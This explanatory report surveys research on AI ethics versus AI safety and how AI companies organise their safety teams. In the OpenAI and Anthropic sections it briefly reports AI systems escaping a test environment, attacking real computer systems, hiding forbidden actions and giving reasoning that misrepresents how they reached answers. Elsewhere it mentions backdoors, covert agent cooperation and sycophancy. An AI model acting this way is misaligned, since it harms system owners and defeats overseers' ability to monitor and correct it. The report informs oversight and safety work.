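Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the contents of 3,555 papers, 1,775 on ethics and 1,780 on safety. The ethics papers are everything that FAccT and AIES published from 2018 onwards. The safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the websites of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. Both sets end in July 2025.

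They describe four ways in which a paper can relate to the other field. In "radical confrontation", the paper's authors try to discredit the other field. In "disengagement", they ignore its arguments. In "compartmentalized coexistence", they include its concerns or methods but keep the two fields' concerns separate. In "critical bridging", they discuss the disagreements openly and look for problems to work on together.

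To sort the papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an AI model, GPT-6 Luna, score each one from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it combines the concerns of both fields. They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high. They left out 19 papers that had no full text online.

| | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
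|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |

In all, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 fell under coexistence, 59 under bridging and 32 under confrontation. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Some argued that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers were more likely to bridge the fields or let them coexist. In one coexistence paper, researchers asked members of the public to deliberate on how a language model should behave and used the results to align it, but said little about the dangers that most concern alignment researchers.

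Forty percent of safety papers mentioned ethics research at least once, while 25% of ethics papers mentioned safety research. Most of these mentions were brief. Sometimes the fields share only a word, as when a technical paper uses "alignment" for the direction of numerical updates during training.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores cannot detect refusal, so the 95.4% does not mean that nearly all researchers are avoiding an argument. Somebody who writes about how robots explore a room has little reason to discuss racial bias in lending. We also can't easily tell whether 95.4% is unusual without a similar count for two other neighbouring fields.

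The papers were fairly difficult to sort. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves: all 172 that it had first placed in one of the three rarer groups, and 100 randomly chosen disengaged papers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are not an independent check because the model's reasons had influenced the people judging it. A few mistakes could also matter in the rare groups because they are so small. If just 1% of the papers the model labelled disengaged belong in other groups, it misplaced about 34, which is more than the whole confrontation group. The overall picture is probably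 right, but the exact difference between, say, 21 bridging papers and 38 is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

### Which topics do both fields study?

Researchers can ignore one another and still work on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up lists of risks and remedies for each field, and one of them then labelled every paper from its title and abstract, using up to three categories. They found considerable overlap, although the fields often asked different questions about the same topic:

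| Shared topic | Ethics research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model's decisions | Can the people affected understand the decision and act on it? | Which internal workings produced the behaviour, and can developers control them? |
| Tests and benchmarks | Do the tests reveal unfair outcomes? | Do they measure reliability and dangerous abilities? |
| System requirements | Do people and the system misunderstand each other? | Did the designers specify the wrong goal or misjudge what the system can do? |
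| Training data | Where did it come from, and does it include abusive or copyrighted material? | What does the model memorise, and what can it learn to do? |
| New conditions after training | Does the system remain fair? | Does it still work? |
| Deliberate misuse | How can people prevent deepfakes and immoral commands? | How can developers stop attacks on the model and its data? |
| Governance | Who is accountable or liable? | Is the system technically reliable throughout its life? |
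| Human values | Whose values should count, and what if they conflict? | How can a model learn what people prefer? |
| People working with AI | What harm comes from the interaction? | What might an agent do on its own or with other agents? |

The fields also share some methods. Researchers in both use red-teaming and techniques that show which parts of an input most influenced a result. They also study "machine unlearning", which is meant to remove particular information from a trained model.

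Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study facial recognition, software that manages workers, the unequal effects of climate damage, and people's ability to challenge an automated decision. Safety researchers study systems that improve themselves, secret cooperation between AI agents, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. They also study backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a model to change its behaviour later. Only safety papers describe what the world might be like after human-level AI arrives.

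Papers that engage with the other field are more likely to discuss values. About 31% of both the bridging papers and the confrontation papers dealt with moral reasoning and human preferences, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as training a model to follow a set of moral principles. Confrontation papers discuss whether it is possible to combine the values of people who disagree into a single training target.

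Engineering problems almost never bring the fields together. None of the 91 bridging and confrontation papers worked on robustness, the ability of a system to cope with attacks or unusual inputs, even though 20% of the disengaged papers did. Papers in all three rarer groups were more likely than disengaged ones to mention discrimination as a risk, but less likely to offer ways of measuring or reducing it. (These last differences were small enough to be due to chance.)

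Yet problems like that of the bank's invented assistant, which approves dialect speakers' bad plans more readily, call for technical work of this kind.

Some harms that ordinary chatbot users could encounter receive little attention from either field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 843 papers on bias in automated decisions, but only 17 on emotional dependency, five on sycophancy, and five on psychosis or suicidal thoughts that conversations with AI may trigger. Their count may have missed some work because each paper could be assigned at most three categories, and researchers may have published more since July 2025.

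A further analysis covered the full text of the 163 papers that were not disengaged. About three quarters of the papers in each field dealt with whether tests of AI systems support the conclusions people draw from them. Ethics researchers complained that benchmarks often lack a definition of what they measure. Alignment researchers found that a tool for detecting whether a model treats a sentence as true might instead detect whether the sentence contains the word "not". Only six of the 163 papers examined whether systems that are safe individually might be dangerous together.

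The wording of safety and ethics papers has grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. This could mean that the fields are converging or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution, that AI writing tools have made scientific papers sound the same.

### What AI companies publish

Research can also be divided by employer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only technical work on building models that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, so it excludes most research on fairness and on products already in use.

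| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Understanding a model's inner workings | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately flawed models for experiments | 1 |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
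| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to what a company gains from each kind of work. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also improves the product, so a company would want it even without any concern about catastrophe. In 2024, they expected research on interacting systems, flawed experimental models and inherently safe designs to progress slowly unless governments, universities or charities paid for it. The count doesn't cover what the companies have done since.

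Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a broader definition that also included fairness, privacy, policy and the effects of products in use. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The papers came from researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Using keywords and then an AI model, Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories.

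Each institution received credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities produced 3,578. About one in six of the company papers and about one in eight of the university papers were on safety and reliability.

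The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and about testing and evaluation. They published little on policy, on the risks of products in use, or on AI agents. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities, and the companies' attention to bias had declined. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality that should be corrected before release, and that they should also measure which users get worse results after release.

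To look more closely at products in use, Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight areas of risk. The counts below again give each institution its share of the authorship:

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
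| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Counting each paper only once, these come to 67 company papers (4% of companies' work on generative AI) and 217 university papers (6% of universities' work). Companies published relatively many papers on false statements, a problem that makes their products visibly worse. Universities published more than six times as many papers on misinformation as companies did. None of the papers on persuasion and similar behaviour dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with a chatbot.

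The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those that have nothing to do with safety. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary of the study, treats it as a share of safety papers when it reports that 96% of the companies' "safety" output stops at concerns that arise before release. Strauss and colleagues also report what proportion of the papers in each area counted as safety research, from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright. If those proportions apply equally to companies and universities, about 32 of the companies' 255 safety papers, or roughly 12%, covered these areas. That is three times the quoted figure, though still a small share.

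The keywords are also a crude way to find research on products in use. They might pick up a paper on predicting share prices because it contains "financial", even if it examines no harm, and miss a study of lonely teenagers and chatbots. Research on testing sometimes covers use after release too. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models examine the papers on testing and evaluation, and estimated that 15% to 35% dealt substantially with real-world use. The proportion was about the same for companies and universities.

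Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect of deployed products to commercial incentives and the influence of ideas about existential risk. Both could play a part, but universities, which don't sell chatbots, devoted only slightly more of their papers to the same areas. A simpler reason may be that companies hold the records of what users ask, what the system answers and when a filter activates, while independent researchers usually see only small or old samples.

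The companies' research choices are especially influential because other researchers cite their work so often. Company papers on generative AI had an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. If anything, these figures understate the companies' influence, because they exclude about 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper.

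*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the study and reaches the same main conclusions. It uses the same sample, so its evidence on the companies also ends in March 2025.

### Work that never becomes a paper

A company's papers are an incomplete record of its safety work. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons to keep research private. A technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and publishing it would help competitors. An attacker could use a detailed account of a company's defences to get around them. Some findings may affect national security. Writing a paper also takes time that a busy team may prefer to spend on other work.

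These reasons apply more to some kinds of work than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, relatively harmless to publish, but think some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep secret. Interpretability may therefore make up a larger share of a company's papers than of its research effort.

Product teams' work is probably the hardest to see in published papers. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although companies use both widely. They also excluded system cards, in which companies report safety tests of a new model. None of these counts would include an engineer's year of work improving a filter, or a manager's decision to delay a feature after complaints. The counts also miss the work of most regulators, which results in rules, investigations and fines.

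The number of papers a company publishes can also change for reasons unrelated to how much research it does. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues cite reports that it was holding papers back for competitive reasons, and note that it had also started developing a product, Gemini. A drop in papers on a problem therefore doesn't show whether a team has stopped studying it or only stopped publishing its work.

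Product teams also don't necessarily use the research that exists. In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and users complained. According to the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI later acknowledged that it had no specific test for sycophancy at the release stage. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, including users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not "yet become part of the deployment process".

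## How do AI companies divide safety work among their teams?

Whether an AI company uses its own safety research depends partly on where in the company the researchers work. The four main options are a central safety team, safety staff inside research, safety staff inside product teams, and a unit under legal or public affairs. Most large companies combine several, and Google and OpenAI have changed the combination repeatedly. Safety staff who work beside a model's builders can see more of the model and change it more easily, but they depend more on those builders. News coverage of a reorganisation usually includes whom the staff now report to, but much less about their budget or powers.

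### Four places to put safety staff

Suppose an analyst finds that her company's new chatbot agrees with users' false beliefs more often than the previous version did. Her options depend on which team she works on.

A safety researcher in the research division can probably test a model before its developers finish it and inspect its training data. If some of the human ratings used in post-training rewarded flattery, she can ask colleagues to repeat that stage without them. Few people elsewhere in the company could correct the problem in training. But the manager who decides her pay and her share of computing power may also have promised to finish the model by a deadline.

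People on a product team see users' complaints and perhaps some of their conversations with the model. They can rewrite the instructions that the model receives with every question, add a warning, or argue for delaying a feature. They usually can't retrain the model, because another team supplies it. Product teams also have growth targets, which may conflict with safety because people may return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them.

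A central safety team serves the whole company and reports to an executive outside research and product. An analyst on the team could run the same test on every model and compare the results, and the engineers she criticises don't decide her pay. However, she depends on them for access, which they may grant only a few days before release. She also needs either a company rule or a good deal of persuasion to make them act on her findings.

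A safety researcher in a legal or public-affairs unit works with people who know what regulators will ask and who can reach the company's top executives. A warning that a feature is probably illegal may change a product faster than a warning that it is unwise. But she is less involved in developing the model, and her division's job is to defend the company to governments and the public. Her managers also have a reason to want less in writing, because a court might read her report that the chatbot harms people.

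A team can be independent of the engineers without being independent of the company. A public-affairs unit, for example, can criticise a model without worrying about its release date, but it may still be reluctant to contradict what the company has told a government.

Companies can reduce the conflict between closeness and independence, which Thompson also saw among overseers of government organisations. They can seat safety staff beside the people who build the models, without letting those builders decide the safety staff's pay. They can also guarantee that a separate division gets a copy of every model by a fixed date. An organisation chart doesn't show whether a team has these protections.

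### Google

Google's Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, advised other teams on following the company's AI principles, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED article from early 2024. RESIN stopped the release of image generators and voice-synthesis programs that people could have used to make deepfakes. Most teams did not have to consult it, although every project had to go through a privacy review. In 2022 RESIN joined the compliance unit of Google's global affairs division. Google said the move was meant to centralise governance across its products, but some RESIN members feared it would skew their work.

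In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in a memo to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also brought all of Google's large-model building together in DeepMind, while Google Research kept computing systems, basic machine learning and applied science. If the Responsible AI teams had stayed in Google Research, they would have worked in a division that no longer built the models they were meant to examine.

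Pichai wrote that other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety, a central team where Google was investing more in AI testing. He said these changes would make responsibility and accountability clearer "at every level" and improve the exchange of information between models, products and users. Google was also standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming.

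The memo came after Google paused the image generator in its Gemini chatbot for producing historically inaccurate pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. Pichai did not mention the episode in the memo, but the changes were suited to that kind of failure because they put some staff near the model and others where they could test products before launch.

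The work of Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, shows how an ethicist can influence AI models by working close to the people who train them. According to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which draws on a profile in the Guardian, Google trains its models not to pretend to be people partly because of his work. In a 267-page report on AI agents, Gabriel and his colleagues treat alignment as a relationship between the AI, its user, its developer and society. On this view, an assistant that flatters its user may be misaligned even if the user is pleased. An ethicist in another division could have made the same recommendations, but would have had to persuade the models' trainers from further away.

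Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind in August 2026, a change he and Sundar Pichai announced to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, so one executive now oversaw both the research and a product with more than 950 million monthly users. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Neither his message nor Hassabis's mentioned DeepMind's responsibility staff.

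Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 of these staff out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The Journal had seen an internal email and discussions on a company message board. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of the story, *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the team's duties included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. One team therefore handled both a typical concern of alignment researchers and one closer to responsible AI. Neither field had published much about the psychological effects of chatbots.

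Some members of the team feared the move would make their research less independent. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to look for. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff worried about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

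Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility. It said that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

This is a reasonable aim. People who test models for dangerous knowledge and people who investigate abuse of Google's products may well duplicate each other's work if they never meet. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about access. In 2024 Google had argued that responsible-AI staff should work close to the models, and in 2026 the staff used much the same argument against leaving DeepMind. (It is unclear how many of the 90 had arrived from Google Research in 2024, so this may not be the same team moving twice.)

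The refused transfers show that Google wanted these people in global affairs even when they preferred to stay near the models, but they don't show why. Google may have wanted to keep the team together, or the research teams may have had no vacancies. The staff's objections were predictions, made before the move took effect in early September. To check them, we would need to know whether the team now gets new Gemini models later than before, and whether Google has blocked or softened any of the team's findings.

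DeepMind also puts some safety staff under the same executive as its legal and policy staff. Stanford University's undated profile *Tom Lue* describes a lawyer who, as a DeepMind vice-president, oversees the legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has had several teams with "safety", "alignment" or "readiness" in their name or purpose, and they did quite different jobs.

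In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team was to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to its other research teams. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised 20%.

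If Fortune's account is right, the broken promise is more informative than the end of the team, because alignment researchers need chips to run experiments. A team that can't get them loses much of its ability to do the work, even if it keeps its name and leaders. Researchers who keep their chips may lose little when their team is formally dissolved.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Miles Brundage, who led this work, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's members elsewhere. He wrote that neither the world nor any leading laboratory was ready for AGI. He left because he wanted more freedom to publish and thought he could be more independent outside the company, although this meant losing access to OpenAI's unreleased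 models and internal discussions.

OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to help employees and the public understand the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Despite its name, the team did not mainly do technical alignment research. In February 2026 OpenAI moved the team's six or seven members to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The company described this as an ordinary reorganisation. The closure may have weakened advocacy for the mission inside OpenAI, but it is poor evidence that the company had cut research on controlling its models.

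The next change affected more of the technical work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI gave Mia Glaese the new title of VP of Research and Safety, and safety teams began to answer to her. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over his position. Heidecke's work had covered model alignment, reward systems that use written rules, and tests for dangerous abilities. Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

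A shared head of research and safety can move people and chips between the two without asking another division. If a safety test needs two more weeks on chips that a training run also needs, that person can prioritize either one. If they choose the training run, the safety staff have no separate executive to argue their case. The effect therefore depends heavily on how Glaese is expected to balance research and safety, which can't be inferred from her title.

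OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which it created in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes and to design ways to prevent them. The newspaper reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) initially repeated this account, then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin conceded that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

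The two accounts match on most practical details. In both, senior staff lead work on separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI that improves itself all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether people who work on separate risks under a common boss are still a team.

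This disagreement could have practical consequences. A model that is slightly too weak at biology and hacking to worry the expert in either field might still help someone break into a laboratory's ordering system and obtain dangerous material. Somebody has to consider both results together. Constantin writes that no single team now has the whole picture, while OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain has it. But Jain runs all of safety systems, so she may have less time to look for such combinations than a dedicated team would.

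Dividing the subjects also has advantages. A biologist who works every day with the researchers training a model may discover a problem earlier than one who tests the finished model. Naming a leader for each risk makes it harder for everyone to assume a colleague is dealing with it.

Constantin emphasises that the change came weeks after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The timing raised suspicion. OpenAI might have weakened an inconvenient team, but it might also have decided that the old structure had failed. According to Constantin, the company's explanation was that it was streamlining before selling shares to the public.

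### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Microsoft and Meta both broke up ethics teams in 2023, with different results for the staff. Microsoft's "ethics and society" team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. According to the newsletter Platformer, it had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, which moved most of the others to different teams. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products. Platformer also obtained a recording of an executive telling the team during the 2022 reorganisation that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get those models to customers very quickly.

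Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it was investing more in responsible AI overall. In 2024 it reported that more than 400 people worked on it, over half of them full-time. If these figures are right, the company did not abandon responsible AI, but the office did a different job from the ethics and society team that closed. Former members of that team told Platformer that designers often couldn't see how the office's principles applied to a particular product, and that the team's job had been to show them. Adding people elsewhere replaces that work only if some of them work directly with designers.

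The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team, sending most members to the group that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Working closer to products gave the staff a better chance of changing a chatbot before its release, but Meta lost a central group that could compare products without working for the people who built them.

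### Anthropic

Anthropic does much of its safety work in research. It lists Alignment, Interpretability, Societal Impacts and the Frontier Red Team among its research teams, along with others for economics, science and engineering. Some safety staff work outside the listed teams. In 2025, for example, the company described a separate Safeguards team that wrote usage policies, built filters and looked for misuse.

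Anthropic's *Alignment* describes the company's Alignment team, in which some researchers develop training methods and data for its model, Claude, and others check that models remain honest and harmless in many situations. Testers who find a fault can take it straight to the people who can correct it. But researchers who hope to show that their training worked may be tempted to choose easy tests. Even careful researchers could train the model on situations too similar to the tests, which would improve its scores more than its behaviour. Keeping some tests secret from the people training the model would reduce this problem.

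Societal Impacts is the closest of these teams to responsible AI. Its staff study how Claude affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, partly by interviewing users. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the team uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour, create new tests and improve products. The Frontier Red Team studies what models can do in areas such as hacking and national security. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* says the team also turns technical findings into evidence for policymakers and industry.

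Together, these two teams work on much the same issues as the 90 people Google moved to global affairs. Anthropic has put both teams in research, even though the Frontier Red Team also deals with governments. Being in research probably gives them better access to models. We can't infer from this how often product managers accept their advice, and the descriptions of the teams come from Anthropic itself.

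A company can also redirect a team without moving it. Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to explain the complete workings of neural networks by breaking them into parts that people could understand. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now favoured research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team would concentrate on detecting bad intentions that a model does not state and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research.

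Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Safety staff had come to rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning out. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI had reported a similar change in GPT-6 Astra. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators then needed to know what had influenced the model's actions, and they could not learn this from its answers alone.

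DeepMind's interpretability researchers had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes their shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems they could directly help solve. Two competing laboratories reached the same conclusion, which suggests that the older programme had become less promising and that Anthropic's change was not simply a response to pressure from its product teams.

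The new work is likely to reach products sooner. Anthropic says its researchers have developed techniques that describe a model's inner workings in plain language and make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. However, fewer people will work on a full explanation of how models think, which might matter more for later systems. The announced change would not appear on an organisation chart.

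### What does a reorganisation prove?

A new reporting line by itself proves little about a company's commitment to safety. It matters much more if staff also lose their jobs, computing power or ability to make others act. Outsiders know much more about whether this happened in some of the changes described above than in others.

| Change | Reporting line | Staff | Budget and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
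| Google, 2024 | From Research to DeepMind; others to Trust and Safety | No cuts announced | More money for testing |
| Google, 2026 | From DeepMind to global affairs | About 90 moved, some unwillingly | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | To other research teams | Both leaders resigned | Reportedly never got its promised computing power |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Under a VP of Research and Safety | Head of safety systems left | Unclear |
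| OpenAI, Preparedness | Subject leaders under the head of safety | No known job losses | Unclear |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Team closed | Last members lost their jobs | Central office kept its role |
| Meta, 2023 | From a central team to product and infrastructure | Mostly moved | Unclear |

Microsoft's layoffs and OpenAI's reported failure to supply computing power are the strongest evidence that the companies gave safety work lower priority, because in each case people lost the means to do parts of it. Google's 2026 move is weaker evidence, but it still matters because the staff knew which meetings, tools and colleagues they relied on, and some thought losing them was serious enough to ask for a different job.

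Companies also reorganise for many reasons unrelated to safety. In the memo that moved Google's Responsible AI teams, Pichai merged the divisions responsible for Android and for the company's devices. Moving or merging a team does not by itself show that a company cares less about the team's work. Showing that safety staff fare worse than others would require comparing how often companies break up safety teams with how often they break up other teams of a similar size, such as those in advertising.

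News coverage makes such a comparison difficult. Journalists have good reason to report the closure of a safety team, but they rarely report that one has hired ten people. Unhappy staff are also more likely than contented staff to leak internal emails. Companies have the opposite bias and usually describe a change as "strengthening" or "streamlining". Facts that a company and its former staff agree on, such as the division of the Preparedness subjects at OpenAI, are a safer starting point than either side's description.

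A team's formal powers can also be a poor guide to its influence. RESIN stopped products even though most teams had no duty to consult it, so its influence must have depended partly on persuasion and on executives who were willing to listen. A transfer can destroy such influence even if the written rules stay the same, because the staff lose the colleagues who trusted them. Repeated transfers are worse, since the staff must keep finding out whom to ask for a model and who will take a bad result seriously.

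## Why do responsible-AI staff find it hard to change products?

Responsible-AI staff can often find a problem in a product, but someone else usually decides whether to fix it. That person is typically a product manager, who sets the product team's priorities and has a launch date to meet. In interviews since 2019, responsible-AI staff have described relying on persuasion, goodwill and friendly executives, much as Google's RESIN team seems to have done. They also said that measures such as compulsory reviews helped, although researchers have barely tested whether these make products safer.

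### The interview studies

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019 who did some responsible-AI work, in jobs ranging from engineering to law. The interviewees worked for 19 organisations on four continents, though 21 of the 26 people were in the United States. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs. Interviewees most often described organisations that acted only after bad publicity or pressure from regulators. One recalled that the subject was so new that people responded, "Whose job is this?"

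Interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) described companies that published principles and then left individual employees to persuade others to follow them. The researchers interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI. Their companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so those who agreed may have been unusually unhappy or unusually free to talk.

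Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) found that ethics work changed products mostly when it also helped the company obey the law, improve quality or deal with a crisis. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, they interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023 who worked on AI ethics at one of eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years.

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) studied generative AI by interviewing 25 product managers in the United States and surveying 303 people in product-related jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. The interviewees either used generative AI in their everyday work or were adding it to products, so some may never have released an AI product.

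These samples are small, and the researchers recruited many participants through personal contacts or recommendations. Only four of the 77 interviews in the three studies of responsible-AI staff were with people who did no responsible-AI work. The studies are good evidence of the obstacles responsible-AI staff experience, but much weaker evidence of why product managers refuse requests, or how often they do.

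Some conditions may also have improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that responsible-AI work mostly depended on individual enthusiasts before 2023. Since then, more companies have created specialist jobs and routine procedures for testing and documentation. In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought others had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. But specialists do not necessarily have the power to change a product.

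### Principles that never reach the product

When a company's executives promise that its products will be fair, somebody has to choose a measure of fairness, set a pass mark, run the test and make the product team act on a failure. If any of these steps is missed, the promise may have no effect on the product. Sociologists call this separation of policy from practice "decoupling". In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali compares it to a school principal who announces a teaching policy but has little control over what happens in the classroom.

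One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended software that shows how well a model works for different groups of people. Engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, but often neither the company nor the law had set one. The engineers' question was reasonable, especially since different measures of fairness can conflict.

A director at a large technology company, whom the researchers call Siva, saw no need for outside help. He had never consulted the company's fairness team, and said a small team could not keep auditing every product. Each product team had its own standards and launch reviews, and he said ethical problems "rarely" came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias. His point about small teams is a fair argument for giving product teams a common standard, but it doesn't show that their own standards were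 good enough.

Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the replies suggest that some product managers are unaware of these teams rather than ignoring them.

A company can also run the right test and do nothing about the result. Ethics staff at one company added a fairness measure to its system for A/B tests, which compare how people use two versions of a product. Engineers could now see the measure beside the usual business figures, but the product team still had the authority to decide what to do about the results. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that getting a measure included was much easier than getting people to act on it.

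### Influence that depends on persuasion

If no rule requires a review, ethics staff have to find out what product teams are planning, choose a product and persuade its team to cooperate. One interviewee's group had engineers, designers and product managers but no product of its own, so its members had to look around the company for products to work on.

Ali and colleagues describe how staff learned to do this. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, found out who had the most influence on a product team and made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, because she thought they were loaded. She offered to help them make a better product instead. (These names, like Siva's, are pseudonyms.)

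This approach can work, but it favours problems that affect many customers. An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote local posts that would help people take part in civic life. The product team objected that so little content would not help it meet its main targets. The same reasoning could count against fixing a serious fault that affects only a few thousand users.

Relying on persuasion also makes scrutiny uneven. Ethics staff worked most closely with product teams that cared about ethics and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed, so the products that most needed review may have been the least likely to get it.

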